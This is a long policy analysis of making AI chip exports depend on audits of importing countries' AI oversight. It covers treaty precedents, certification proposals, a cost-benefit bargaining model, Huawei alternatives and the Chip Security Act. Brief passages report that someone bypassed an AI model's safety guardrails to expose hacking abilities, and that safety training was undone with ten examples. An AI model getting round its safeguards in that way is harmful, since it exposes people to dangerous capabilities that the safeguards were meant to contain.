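In practice, trade law places few limits on the United States. It has blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case unresolved by appealing. The United States did this after panels in 2022 rejected its national security defense of steel and aluminum tariffs. In December 2022, China filed a complaint about the chip controls the United States had introduced that October, and American officials replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security.

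WTO rules would matter more if several countries ran a certification scheme together. Japan, South Korea and the EU rely on trade law to protect their own exports, so their governments would find it easier to join a scheme that could survive a WTO challenge.

### What the working regimes share

The ozone treaty and the FAA ratings have the clearest record of changing what governments do. The nuclear condition has done better at controlling supply. The table compares these arrangements with the FATF and the November 2026 chip list on three features that seem to matter.

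| Regime | How narrow the standard is | Whether the assessor has a stake in the sale | Who withholds access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Narrow: account for all nuclear material | No | Most suppliers, with exceptions for Russian and Chinese sales |
| Ozone | Narrow: limits on listed chemicals | Partly, since members trade with each other | All members |
| FAA ratings | Moderate: supervision of airlines | Indirectly, through American airlines | The United States alone |
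| FATF lists | Broad: 40 recommendations and 11 measures of results | Indirectly, since members compete for finance | Banks and investors worldwide |
| November 2026 chip list | Unpublished | Yes, the assessor's government promotes chip exports | The United States alone |

A narrow standard makes it easier to tell whether a country has met it. Inspectors can measure plutonium, and customs officers can count barrels of CFCs. Of the three things an exporter might judge, data center security is the easiest to measure, followed by export control enforcement and then AI oversight. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying AI oversight on the model of aviation and finance bodies, but the FAA and the FATF had detailed standards to apply before they rated any country.

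When the assessor is separate from the seller, the buyer and other suppliers can trust that the result did not depend on a competitor wanting the buyer's market or on the buyer promising a large order. The India waiver and the Saudi agreement show that this protection is limited, because a supplier can still decide to sell even when inspectors report exactly what a country has and has not accepted.

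Supplier countries had to act together where buyers could choose among them, and French resistance kept the nuclear condition out of the guidelines for 17 years. The United States has been able to act alone on aviation because foreign airlines want access to its passengers, which no other country can offer. Chips are currently more like aviation, since American rules cover nearly all advanced chips. If Huawei's chips become good and plentiful enough, the chip market will become more like the reactor market of the 1970s, and China could hold out against a joint condition as France did.

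Chip suppliers also have less leverage after a sale than nuclear suppliers do. A reactor needs fuel for decades, and a supplier that stops sending it can eventually shut the reactor down if the owner finds no replacement. An H100 needs only electricity and maintenance, so a government that has filled its data centers can abandon its promises and keep using the chips, although they will fall behind newer chips within a few years. The threat of losing access is therefore strongest while a country is still building its data centers.

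In several of these regimes, the suppliers followed the same rules they imposed on buyers. American shrimpers used turtle excluder devices before Congress required Thai shrimpers to use them, members of the ozone treaty gave up their own CFCs, and Germany and Japan, which sell nuclear equipment, let IAEA inspectors into their own reactors. The five recognized nuclear powers are the exception, which other countries have resented for half a century. If the United States withheld chips from countries that did not supervise AI developers, those countries would ask how closely the United States supervised its own developers.

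## Chips as the reward for passing an audit of AI oversight

The idea of tying chip access to AI oversight is older than the January 2025 tiers. In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would check whether each country regulated civilian AI to an agreed minimum standard. Member governments would restrict trade with countries that had not passed.

### An international body that certifies countries

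The organization's assessors would examine a country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and leave individual companies to the national regulator. Trager and colleagues excluded military AI because they expected agreement on it to take longer.

As one example of a standard, they sketched a national law with three kinds of license:

- A developer would need a license for any model trained with more than a set number of operations, such as 10^24. It would describe the training data and hardware to the regulator in advance, and the developer or an outside tester would assess the model's risks.
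- A company that trains such models would need a license of its own, which would depend on its security and its record of following the rules.
- A data center with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need a license. Its operator would have to account for its chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers that train frontier models.

Members could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export chips and AI models to those countries. The import ban would mostly hurt countries that sell AI services abroad, while the export ban would hurt countries that want to build data centers.

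In a stronger version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Sanctions are often weak because each government loses sales when it stops trading with a violator and would rather leave the punishment to others. With the ban already in its law, a government would have to change the law to avoid enforcing it. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, other members could drop the requirement.

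The stronger version would also burden a country that only wants chips. If China had no certificate, Kenya could lose its own unless it banned Chinese AI products, possibly including free models that Kenyan companies build on.

### Chips for Peace and later proposals

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would offer importing countries more in return. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop nonmembers from undercutting them. Receiving countries would help design the benefits, which might include cash, reserved computing power or cheap access to AI models. The safety rules would apply only to models with dangerous capabilities.

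Experts from the central organization would inspect members, who would also evaluate each other. O'Keefe also expected influential governments to use their intelligence agencies and diplomats to find and fix lapses. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

Belfield (2025) linked chips to regulation most directly, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless an international agency had found that the country met agreed safeguards. Governments would first register chips, then audit the records of who held them, then require security features in the chips themselves, and only then make access depend on AI oversight. Belfield thought this might take years or decades.

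Another proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would have national export agencies set chip quantities according to safety, geopolitics and a country's development needs. This would be flexible, but a government that was denied chips could not easily tell whether the reason was its safety rules or its foreign policy.

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders included an oversight condition in his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws "comparable" to a list of American laws that Congress has not yet passed. One of these would require the federal government to approve AI products before release. Others would protect workers from displacement, let communities reject data centers and require union jobs.

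The bill has no auditor and no procedure for deciding which foreign laws are comparable, so the Commerce Department would presumably decide. Because the export ban would start on the day of enactment, it would stop sales to nearly every country at once. The bill would also halt data center construction in the United States until Congress passed the listed laws. The bill would therefore work more as a worldwide pause than as a reward for good regulation.

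### Applying for certification

Suppose the main chip exporters have set up a certifier, and Kenya wants 20,000 H100s for a data center near Nairobi. Kenya helped found the international network of AI safety institutes, so its government might be interested in certification.

Kenyan buyers don't need an American license for those chips today, so the United States can't offer Kenya access as a reward. It would first have to require licenses for nearly every country, as the January 2025 rule did. To Kenya, the scheme would be a loss of access that it could reverse by passing an audit.

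The exporters would also have to decide what happens while countries wait. If the certifier could audit 20 countries a year, auditing 150 would take seven and a half years. Giving all applicants temporary status would avoid punishing countries at the back of the line, but it would also let a government apply, receive chips and put off reform.

To apply, Kenya might submit its laws, name its regulator and list its large data centers and developers. The European Union's members share a regulator for the most advanced models, so the Union could submit a single application covering oversight of those models.

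### Setting the standard

The certifier would have to decide which models a country must regulate. Trager and colleagues give an example threshold of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 that Belfield described as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. At 40 percent of peak speed, the Nairobi data center could perform 10^24 operations in about a day and a half, and 10^26 in just under five months. Kenya's regulator might face a stream of applications under the lower threshold and have nothing to review for years under the higher one.

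Any fixed threshold will also miss some dangerous work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A developer could do this to a powerful model without coming near either threshold.

The standard would have to suit countries that host data centers but have few developers. Foreign customers might do most of the training in Nairobi, so a Kenyan law that looked strict but covered only Kenyan developers could miss most of it. For Kenya, the data center license would probably matter most, because it would require the operator to know which customers were training large models and whether those customers were licensed.

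### Auditing a regulator that has had little to regulate

A government can copy a model law in a few months. Trager and colleagues cite a rise in the share of countries complying with international recommendations on money laundering, from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but they note that money laundering itself is hard to measure.

Auditors usually look at past cases to judge whether an oversight system works in practice. Kenya's regulator might not have any, because nobody had yet tried to train a frontier model there. Auditors could instead test the system by posing as an unlicensed developer and trying to rent 5,000 chips, or by giving the regulator a week to identify every customer using more than 1,000 chips and comparing its answer with the operator's records. They could also check whether the regulator's staff understood a model's safety tests well enough to challenge them.

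Exporting governments might try to influence the result, for example to favor a large investor or put pressure on a country in a trade dispute. The certifier could reduce this risk by drawing assessors from countries that don't sell chips, paying them from a common fund and publishing their reports. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some seats on the certifier's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That would encourage those countries to join, but it would also give chip exporters a say over the body that audits their customers.

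An exporter could refuse chips to a country that passed its audit without having to influence the audit. Trager and colleagues expected certification to be necessary for chip exports but probably not sufficient. Kenya, for example, could spend years building a regulator, pass its audit and still be refused chips for an unrelated reason. To make the reward believable, exporters would have to commit in advance to approving sales to certified countries unless they had specific evidence against the buyer.

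### Countries that can't afford a regulator

Kenya might not be able to hire people who can evaluate frontier models, since AI companies pay them far more than most governments can. Trager and colleagues would let the international organization monitor companies on a government's behalf. Kenya would then not need its own laboratory, though it would still need a law that let it punish violators.

The organization could also send trainers. After an aviation audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped Kyrgyz officials fix a serious safety problem.

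A small charge on chip sales could pay for some of this. If the 20,000 chips cost $25,000 each, a 1 percent charge would raise $5 million, which might fund a small regulator for a year or two. A country that bought few chips would raise almost nothing. Wealthier members would have to cover the rest. O'Keefe warns that international arms control bodies have often been short of money.

### Turning a grade into a chip allowance

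A pass-or-fail audit would put a lot of pressure on one decision. The certifier could instead give one of several grades, and exporters could set a chip allowance for each. The limits from January 2025 could serve as example allowances.

| Finding on AI oversight | Allowance | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator lacks basic legal powers | 1,700 H100s per buyer each year | Any |
| The regulator has the powers but hasn't shown it can use them | 50,000 H100s for the country | Running and adapting existing models |
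| The regulator has passed practical tests | No fixed limit | Any, including frontier training under license |

Kenya's 20,000 chips would fit within the middle allowance. Its government would have reason to seek the top grade only if someone wanted to train frontier models in Kenya or the country needed more than 50,000 chips.

The limits on use are important because a cap on the number of chips would do little by itself to prevent unsupervised training. An allowance large enough to be an attractive reward is also enough to train a powerful model. Exporters would have to limit a country to about 8,000 H100s to keep it below 10^26 operations a year, and to about 80 to keep it below 10^24.

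Exporters would then have to combine this grade with their judgments of export control enforcement and data center security. Suppose Kenya scored 90 out of 100 on export control enforcement, 85 on security and 20 on AI oversight. Its average of 65 might seem acceptable, but using it would let Kenya make up for having almost no AI oversight by enforcing export controls well.

If exporters instead required a minimum score on each, they could end up refusing a Kenyan hospital 200 chips because Kenya had no rules on frontier training, which would make little sense. It might be better to require good enforcement against diversion for all large sales, and good AI oversight only for big clusters that could train frontier models. Exporters would need to publish the three results separately so that Kenya knew which one was limiting what it could buy.

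### Repeat audits and loss of status

The certifier would need to return, perhaps every three years, and sooner if Kenya changed its law or a dangerous model came out of a Kenyan data center. AI changes quickly, so a regulator that didn't adapt could become less effective. Kenya would also need warning before the certifier raised the standard, since its parliament might take a year to pass an amendment.

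If a new Kenyan government abolished the regulator, Kenya could lose all access to hardware and software under O'Keefe's proposal. That might hurt hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong, as well as foreign companies with data centers there. Members would therefore be reluctant to impose the penalty, and Kenya's government would know it.

Exporters could instead freeze new sales for large clusters and let repairs and small orders continue, much like the American freeze on new air routes. Before the freeze, Kenya should get written reasons and time to respond. Belfield would let members reassess a country that returns to compliance. This would be useful only if members said in advance who would do the new audit and how soon.

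### Which exporters would have to agree

Belfield counts five essential places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. According to O'Keefe, TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. The United States could start alone, because its export rules already apply to chips made in Taiwan. But then it would control the reward and probably the certifier, so other governments would have little reason to see the audit as international.

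Other chip-exporting countries might need new laws. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025), which was about controls aimed at China, argued that American chip controls depend on whether allies can impose their own controls outside the traditional export control regimes. An oversight condition would raise a similar problem. A Japanese official, for example, would need legal authority to refuse a sale because the buyer's country had a weak AI regulator.

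Taiwan's status complicates the choice of institution. Taiwan could not be a member of a certifier that was a UN agency, although its factories make most of the chips. An independent organization founded by a group of governments could include it. Trager and colleagues left both options open and described a third, a smaller club of aligned countries. A club could start sooner, but countries outside it would be less likely to accept its standards.

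Even a broad agreement could fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes shared export controls with licenses from an international authority, but finds that such an agreement is hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it. If South Korea, for example, sold to uncertified countries, its companies would gain customers at the other members' expense.

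### Whether US law allows an oversight condition

The *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* doesn't mention AI oversight, but the U.S. Commerce Department could probably use it to make chip exports conditional on an audit of the importing country's AI oversight. The act allows controls needed to significantly further U.S. foreign policy or to meet declared U.S. international obligations. Its listed purposes include preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, protecting human rights and carrying out commitments under international agreements.

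Commerce could argue that a country with no AI oversight might let a developer release a model that helps people make biological weapons. The argument would be stronger if the United States had joined an international agreement on AI oversight, because Commerce would then be carrying out a commitment.

The department already has the practical powers it would need. Under the U.S. Code, it can require licenses, attach conditions to them, revoke them and create exceptions. It uses conditions for varied purposes. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that a seller's shipments of an H200-class chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. This condition helps protect U.S. supply and is unrelated to how safely the buyer uses the chips.

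Commerce has some experience with AI safety as well. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a 2026 letter required a license for any transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to foreigners. Reports suggested that someone had found a way around the models' safety guardrails, exposing dangerous hacking abilities. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on July 1, after its guardrails were tightened. This shows that the government can use export law to respond to a safety failure, but judging a foreign government's regulator would be a larger step than judging an American company's models.

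The 2018 act also requires the government to consider how controls affect the American economy and technological leadership. Controls the United States imposes alone should protect specific security or foreign policy interests, and Commerce must have a process for assessing whether buyers can get comparable goods elsewhere. But the law exempts most export control decisions from ordinary court review, so Congress would probably do more than judges to enforce these requirements.

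The act contains a model for judging foreign governments. If the Secretary of State finds that a government has repeatedly supported international terrorism, and that certain exports could help its military or its support for terrorism, those exports need a license. The finding must normally be published. One way to reverse it is for the president to certify to Congress that the government has not supported terrorism for six months and has promised not to do so in the future. Congress could write a similar procedure for AI oversight and add a published standard and an outside assessor.

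Without a law requiring an oversight condition, one administration could adopt it and the next could drop it. The current State Department is promoting lighter AI regulation abroad, so it is unlikely to ask Commerce to reward stricter rules.

### Does it mix safety with rivalry?

American chip controls mainly target China, so other countries may suspect that a safety audit does too. Chinese rules already require many public AI services to pass a security assessment before release, though the assessment largely concerns political content. The United States has no federal law requiring approval of frontier models. An audit that emphasized approval before release could therefore rate China above the United States, but Washington would almost certainly still block sales of the best American chips to China.

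Belfield replies that an agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips if it could prove that it met the safeguards. This is convincing only if exporters would sell to China once it passed the audit. It would be more honest to tell China that the refusal rested on military concerns, and to use the scheme for countries the exporters are willing to sell to. O'Keefe warns that excluding China is risky, because the arrangement would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry.

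Governments also want to use chips to bargain for other things. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping country tiers, treating India, Israel and Poland better, and using chips to make deals with countries that might otherwise side with China. If Washington has already offered a country chips in return for removing Huawei equipment and investing in American data centers, it may have little left to offer that country for passing an AI oversight law.

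Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that governments shouldn't rely on export controls alone. It suggests combining them with training thresholds, controls on who can use AI models and checks on cloud customers. It also warns that people will exploit the gaps if each country does this separately. This warning supports shared standards, but it doesn't require chip exporters to enforce them.

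### Does it lock in the exporters' advantage?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and 30 of those have the processors needed for AI. Most governments therefore already depend on foreign companies for AI computing. Gomes argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative pushes users toward smugglers, offshore providers and other unsupervised sources.

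Belfield accepts that importing countries might see the scheme as unfair and expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to be among those that object. Belfield replies that chip controls already affect the whole world, so a system with rules and a way to qualify would be an improvement.

That reply now works better for some countries than for others. Malaysia needs licenses and has no published way to get off the November 2026 list, so it could gain from a clear standard. Kenya doesn't need licenses, so it would lose access it already has. O'Keefe's offer of shared benefits would make the bargain fairer only if wealthy members kept sharing them after the restrictions were in place.

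### Is the standard ready?

O'Keefe acknowledges that the content of AI safety standards is undecided, partly because researchers don't know how to solve some of the problems the standards should address. A detailed standard adopted now could force many countries to make the same mistakes.

Belfield answers that nuclear inspections also started small. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its members did not agree on the current model for inspections until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. An early AI standard could be similarly modest. It could require that a regulator know who is training the largest models and be able to demand their safety test results and stop a release. These powers would remain useful as the tests improved.

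A narrow standard like this would be easier to audit, but a country could meet it and still make bad decisions about which models to release. Relying on large training runs to trigger oversight is also a risk. Belfield's plan assumes that computing power will remain the main driver of AI progress, and Belfield says the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training changed that.

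### Certifying data centers, companies or chips instead

Exporters could certify the sites and organizations that use the chips instead of judging governments. The January 2025 rule did this for data center security, and a new scheme could add safety requirements for AI developers. Belfield sees a spectrum between these two approaches, since an international agency could monitor companies and large data centers while national governments kept their own regulators.

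| What is certified | What an assessor can check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Laws, and the regulator's staff and powers | A poorly run data center |
| Data center | Chips, security and customer records | A customer releases a dangerous model it trained there |
| Company | Safety tests and release decisions | Other companies in the country ignore the standard |
| Chip | Location or participation in large clusters | A permitted user trains an unsafe model |

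An assessor could inspect the Nairobi data center long before Kenya's parliament passed an AI law. An operator's access to chips would then depend on its own conduct rather than on the government's delays or the country's grade. Exporters could also suspend one company without cutting off everyone else.

But a private certificate does not give anyone the legal power to stop a dangerous release. If a developer trained its model in Nairobi and then left, the data center could refuse its future business but could not recall the model. A company might also accept strict conditions while it needed chips and abandon them later. A national regulator could fine or prosecute the company if the law applied to it and the regulator was willing to act.

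Another option is to build some of the checks into the hardware. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes varying export terms according to chips' safety and security features, which would encourage manufacturers to develop them. Export controls can't prevent misuse of a chip once it has been smuggled, but a limit built into the chip might. Gomes also favors hardware checks but acknowledges that older chips without them are a problem. A chip that reports its location could help catch smugglers, but it wouldn't show whether a company had tested its model properly.

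Exporters could combine these approaches. They could let the Nairobi data center buy enough chips to run existing models once an assessor had approved its security and customer checks, and hold back larger training clusters until Kenya had a working regulator. Kenya would get some benefit early, and its government would still have something to gain from an oversight law. But the first batch of chips might be enough for most Kenyan companies, leaving few of them with a reason to push for the law.

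## When chip access is worth enough to change a government's policy

A government that adopts new rules in return for chips has to hire inspectors or set up a regulator before its companies know whether they will get any. It may later find that the companies could have had the chips anyway, or managed without them.

### A simple bargaining condition

Suppose American chips would be worth V to a country each year, after it has paid for them, and its best alternative would be worth A. If p is the country's chance of getting the American chips, and it uses the alternative when it doesn't get them, its expected benefit is

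p × V + (1 − p) × A

Now suppose compliance raises the chance from p₀ to p₁ and costs C a year. The country gains by complying if

(p₁ − p₀) × (V − A) > C

The improvement in the country's chances, times the extra value of American chips over the alternative, has to exceed the cost.

In a hypothetical case where 50,000 chips are worth $10,000 each per year, V is $500 million. An alternative worth 60 percent of that leaves a gap of $200 million. If compliance raises the chance of access from 50 to 90 percent, it is worth 0.4 × $200 million, or $80 million a year, which is more than the cost of a $30 million regime. If compliance raises the chance by only 10 points, it is worth $20 million, which is less than the regime costs.

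| Alternative, as a share of the value of US chips | Rise in the chance of access | Yearly gain | Worth a $30 million regime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 points | $80 million | Yes |
| 60% | 10 points | $20 million | No |
| 85% | 40 points | $30 million | Break-even |
| 30% | 10 points | $35 million | Yes |

A country that values American chips highly may still have little reason to comply if it has a good alternative or expects to get the chips anyway.

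The condition treats a country as a single decision maker, which overstates the government's incentive to change its policy. Most of the $80 million gain would go to data center owners and their customers, while the government would pay for the regime. If the government collected a fifth of the gain in taxes, it would receive $16 million and spend $30 million. It might still go ahead for the sake of jobs, but the finance ministry could reasonably object.

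Enforcing American rules strictly would cost Malaysia more than salaries, because its data centers would lose Chinese tenants. An AI oversight law could be much cheaper for a country with few developers, so a fairly small reward might persuade it to pass one.

### Who depends on imported chips

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The US share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch data reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

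Epoch AI works from customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Smuggling makes China's share less certain. Epoch separately estimates that the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 was equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

Outside China, almost every country that wants a large AI data center needs chips designed in America. This gives Washington less leverage than it might, because much of the demand can be met whatever the host government does. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Some of that computing power is outside America, and the November 2026 list exempts American-owned data centers from its license requirement.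 A Malaysian bank can therefore rent computing from an American cloud company's data center near Kuala Lumpur whether or not Malaysian customs has improved.

A local company that wants to own the chips has more to lose, and so does a government that wants its own data center because it doesn't trust foreign companies with its records. V − A is large for these buyers, and they are the ones who might lobby for reform.

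### What Huawei's chips are worth to a foreign buyer

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and its Ascend line is the most likely alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026. The B300 can perform up to 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, and the 950DT 2 quadrillion. The B300 costs roughly $40,000. The 950DT has no reliable public price, so Epoch assumed $20,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on the 950DT buys about 30 percent as much 4-bit arithmetic as a dollar spent on the B300.

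A dollar buys the same amount of memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip can read stored data. Arithmetic matters most for training models, while bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model can generate answers.

The 60 percent in the example could therefore be too high for a country that wants to train models and too low for one that wants to run them. A 40-point rise in the chance of access would be worth $140 million if an alternative were worth only 30 percent as much as American chips, and nothing if the alternative were worth as much as they are.

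Buyers would probably do worse with Huawei's chips than these specifications suggest, because Nvidia's software lets them use more of each chip's capacity. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects even Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

Huawei also has few chips to sell. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million much faster ones. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years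 behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

These totals are less reassuring for an exporter bargaining with one small country. The old cap for a middle-tier country was computing power equal to 50,000 H100s, which is less than 6 percent of what Huawei will make this year. If China was willing to leave its own developers short, it could supply a few favored governments on that scale, but not Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Latin America at once.

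Huawei has been looking for foreign customers throughout 2026:

- In June, its cloud chief for Latin America said it was considering using Ascend chips there, according to Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.
- In July, Chen (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, reported that it planned to start selling in South Korea by the end of the year.
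- In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) named Malaysia and Egypt as markets it was exploring.
- On November 30, it began renting clusters of Ascend 950s to customers outside China, two months after launching the service at home, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

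Malaysia is the most concrete case. In September it was considering an older chip, the Ascend 910C, for a $494 million government project meant to keep national data under Malaysian control. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reported that the number of chips was unclear and that the government had not announced a supplier. If half the budget went on chips at $20,000 each, it would buy about 12,000. Huawei could easily fill that order, which would be less than 1 percent of its production this year.

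The United States has also tried to make the alternative less attractive. In May 2025, BIS warned that using the 910C and similar Huawei chips anywhere could violate American export rules. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, notes that Malaysia was considering these same chips. A data center company that also buys from Nvidia would have good reason to avoid them, but a government agency that never expected to buy many American chips would have less reason to.

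### Renting, open models and cheaper AI

A country that can't import chips can rent them somewhere else. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) notes that even Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Renting suits a Kenyan university that needs 200 chips for a month, but it does little for a government that wants construction jobs, local ownership or control over sensitive data. Chip access is therefore worth more as a reward to countries that want to host data centers than to countries that just want to use AI.

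Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a similar effect. A ministry that can adapt a free model doesn't need a training cluster, though it still needs chips to run the model. Huawei's chips also compare best with Nvidia's at running models. But good free models may lead more people to use AI, and so raise demand for chips of every kind.

Selling a country American chips doesn't mean its companies will use American AI. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. If Washington wants a country to stick with American chips, cloud services and models in return for chip access, it may be disappointed even when that country keeps every promise about smuggling.

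The computing power needed for any particular task is also falling. Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 50,000 H100s to train today would take about 2,200 in three years. The rate may well be faster now. A country satisfied with today's best models could therefore wait, then train an equivalent with a much smaller order or with Huawei's chips. Waiting wouldn't work for a country that wants to keep up with the leaders, who get the same savings and have more chips.

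### What happens after the chips arrive

Suppose the country in the example complies and receives its 50,000 chips, then wants 10,000 more the next year. Each American chip is worth $4,000 a year more than the alternative, so the new order is worth $40 million more, and a 40-point difference in the chance of access is worth $16 million. The regime still costs $30 million. The government now has a reason to let the regime weaken, even though neither the regime nor the chips have changed.

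The regime would stay worthwhile only if the country wanted at least 18,750 new chips a year. Many countries might, because AI computing is growing quickly. The world's total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country that bought 1 percent of the world's computing power and then stopped buying would have about 0.3 percent after one year and 0.09 percent after two.

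*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found slower growth in new sales, about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Even at that rate, a country that wanted to keep its share would need to buy one and a half times as much computing power each year as it already had, so the exporter would keep its leverage. But a country that only wants to run tax software and hospital records may not need another large order for years.

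Controlling repairs gives an exporter only limited leverage. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted training around 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had required a new chip, Meta would have had to replace about 8 percent of its chips each year. At that rate, a data center that could get no spares would still have more than three quarters of its chips after three years.

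BIS can license a sale on the condition that the buyer reports on its chips for years afterward. A company that stops reporting risks losing access to other American goods as well as AI chips. This threat works better against companies than governments. If a parliament repealed its AI oversight law, a data center that had kept its own promises would still be complying with its license, unless BIS had made the law a condition.

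Exporters could also deliver in installments. If the country received 10,000 chips a year for five years, it would still be waiting for 40,000 after the first batch, and a 40-point difference in the chance of getting them would be worth $64 million a year. After the fourth batch, that difference would be worth only $16 million a year. Installments therefore only delay the problem, and they are expensive for an owner who has borrowed money to build the whole data center at once.

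### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

An exporter can enforce conditions on delivered chips only if it knows where they are, and trade records suggest that exporters often don't. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

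The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require checks on exported AI chips. It is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over alleged sales to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, senators were planning to add it to the annual defense bill with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to a news report republished by Senator Banks' office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

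By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had acted (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiations over the Chip Security Act were continuing in mid-November, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. Congress nearly always passes the defense bill, so the act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the bill.

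Under the version the House committee approved, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Commerce could choose an inspection, a statement from the company, or a location signal from the chip itself. A location signal would rely on ping times to a trusted server, as BIS suggested for validated companies in January 2025. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometers from the server. That would be precise enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not one data center from its neighbor.

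Rehman, who has no legal training and based the criticism on a reading of the bill, found two problems that seem real. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections but not surprise ones, so a smuggler could prepare for them. It would also give the Commerce Department two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill passed this month, those mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030, when many of the chips now on order would be obsolete.

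The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the checks would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that location features could create security holes in chips that the United States and its allies rely on.

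Location checks would show the exporter that a chip had moved, but would not switch it off. The bill says it should not be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that could hinder a chip. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, describes this as an explicit ban on kill switches. The wording it quotes is weaker, because it could still leave others free to add one. Either way, an exporter that learned of a violation would have to respond by withholding future chips, which would put little pressure on a country that doesn't need many more.

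### Whether Washington keeps its side of the bargain

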